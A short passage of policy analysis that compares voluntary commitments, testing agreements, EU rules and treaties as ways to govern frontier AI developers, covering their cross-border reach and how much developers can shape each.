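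All four forms can have effects across borders, but in different ways. A commitment can cover users everywhere if the company chooses. A testing agreement helps people abroad only when the institute shares what it learns or the company fixes the model for all its customers. EU rules apply to American developers because they want to sell there. Those rules also protect a user in Kenya if the developer sells the same evaluated model worldwide, but the developer could release the model elsewhere first. A treaty binds companies only in the states that join it.

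Companies have the most influence over their own commitments, since they can refuse any wording they dislike. They also have leverage in a testing agreement, because the institute needs their cooperation and outsiders cannot see the terms. Developers could lobby the drafters of the EU's code, but independent experts wrote the text, and the Act applied even to companies that rejected the code. Developers would not sign a treaty, but they could still lobby the legislators who must ratify it and the officials who write the domestic rules. Existing deception law gives them the least chance to shape the rules, because legislators wrote most of it long before frontier AI existed.

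Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call as EU members. If OpenAI released a model in Europe without an outside evaluation, they could take the matter to the AI Office, which can demand an explanation and impose a fine. Canada obtained the same promise in Paris but cannot use the EU's law. It would have to ask OpenAI to reconsider or pass its own law.
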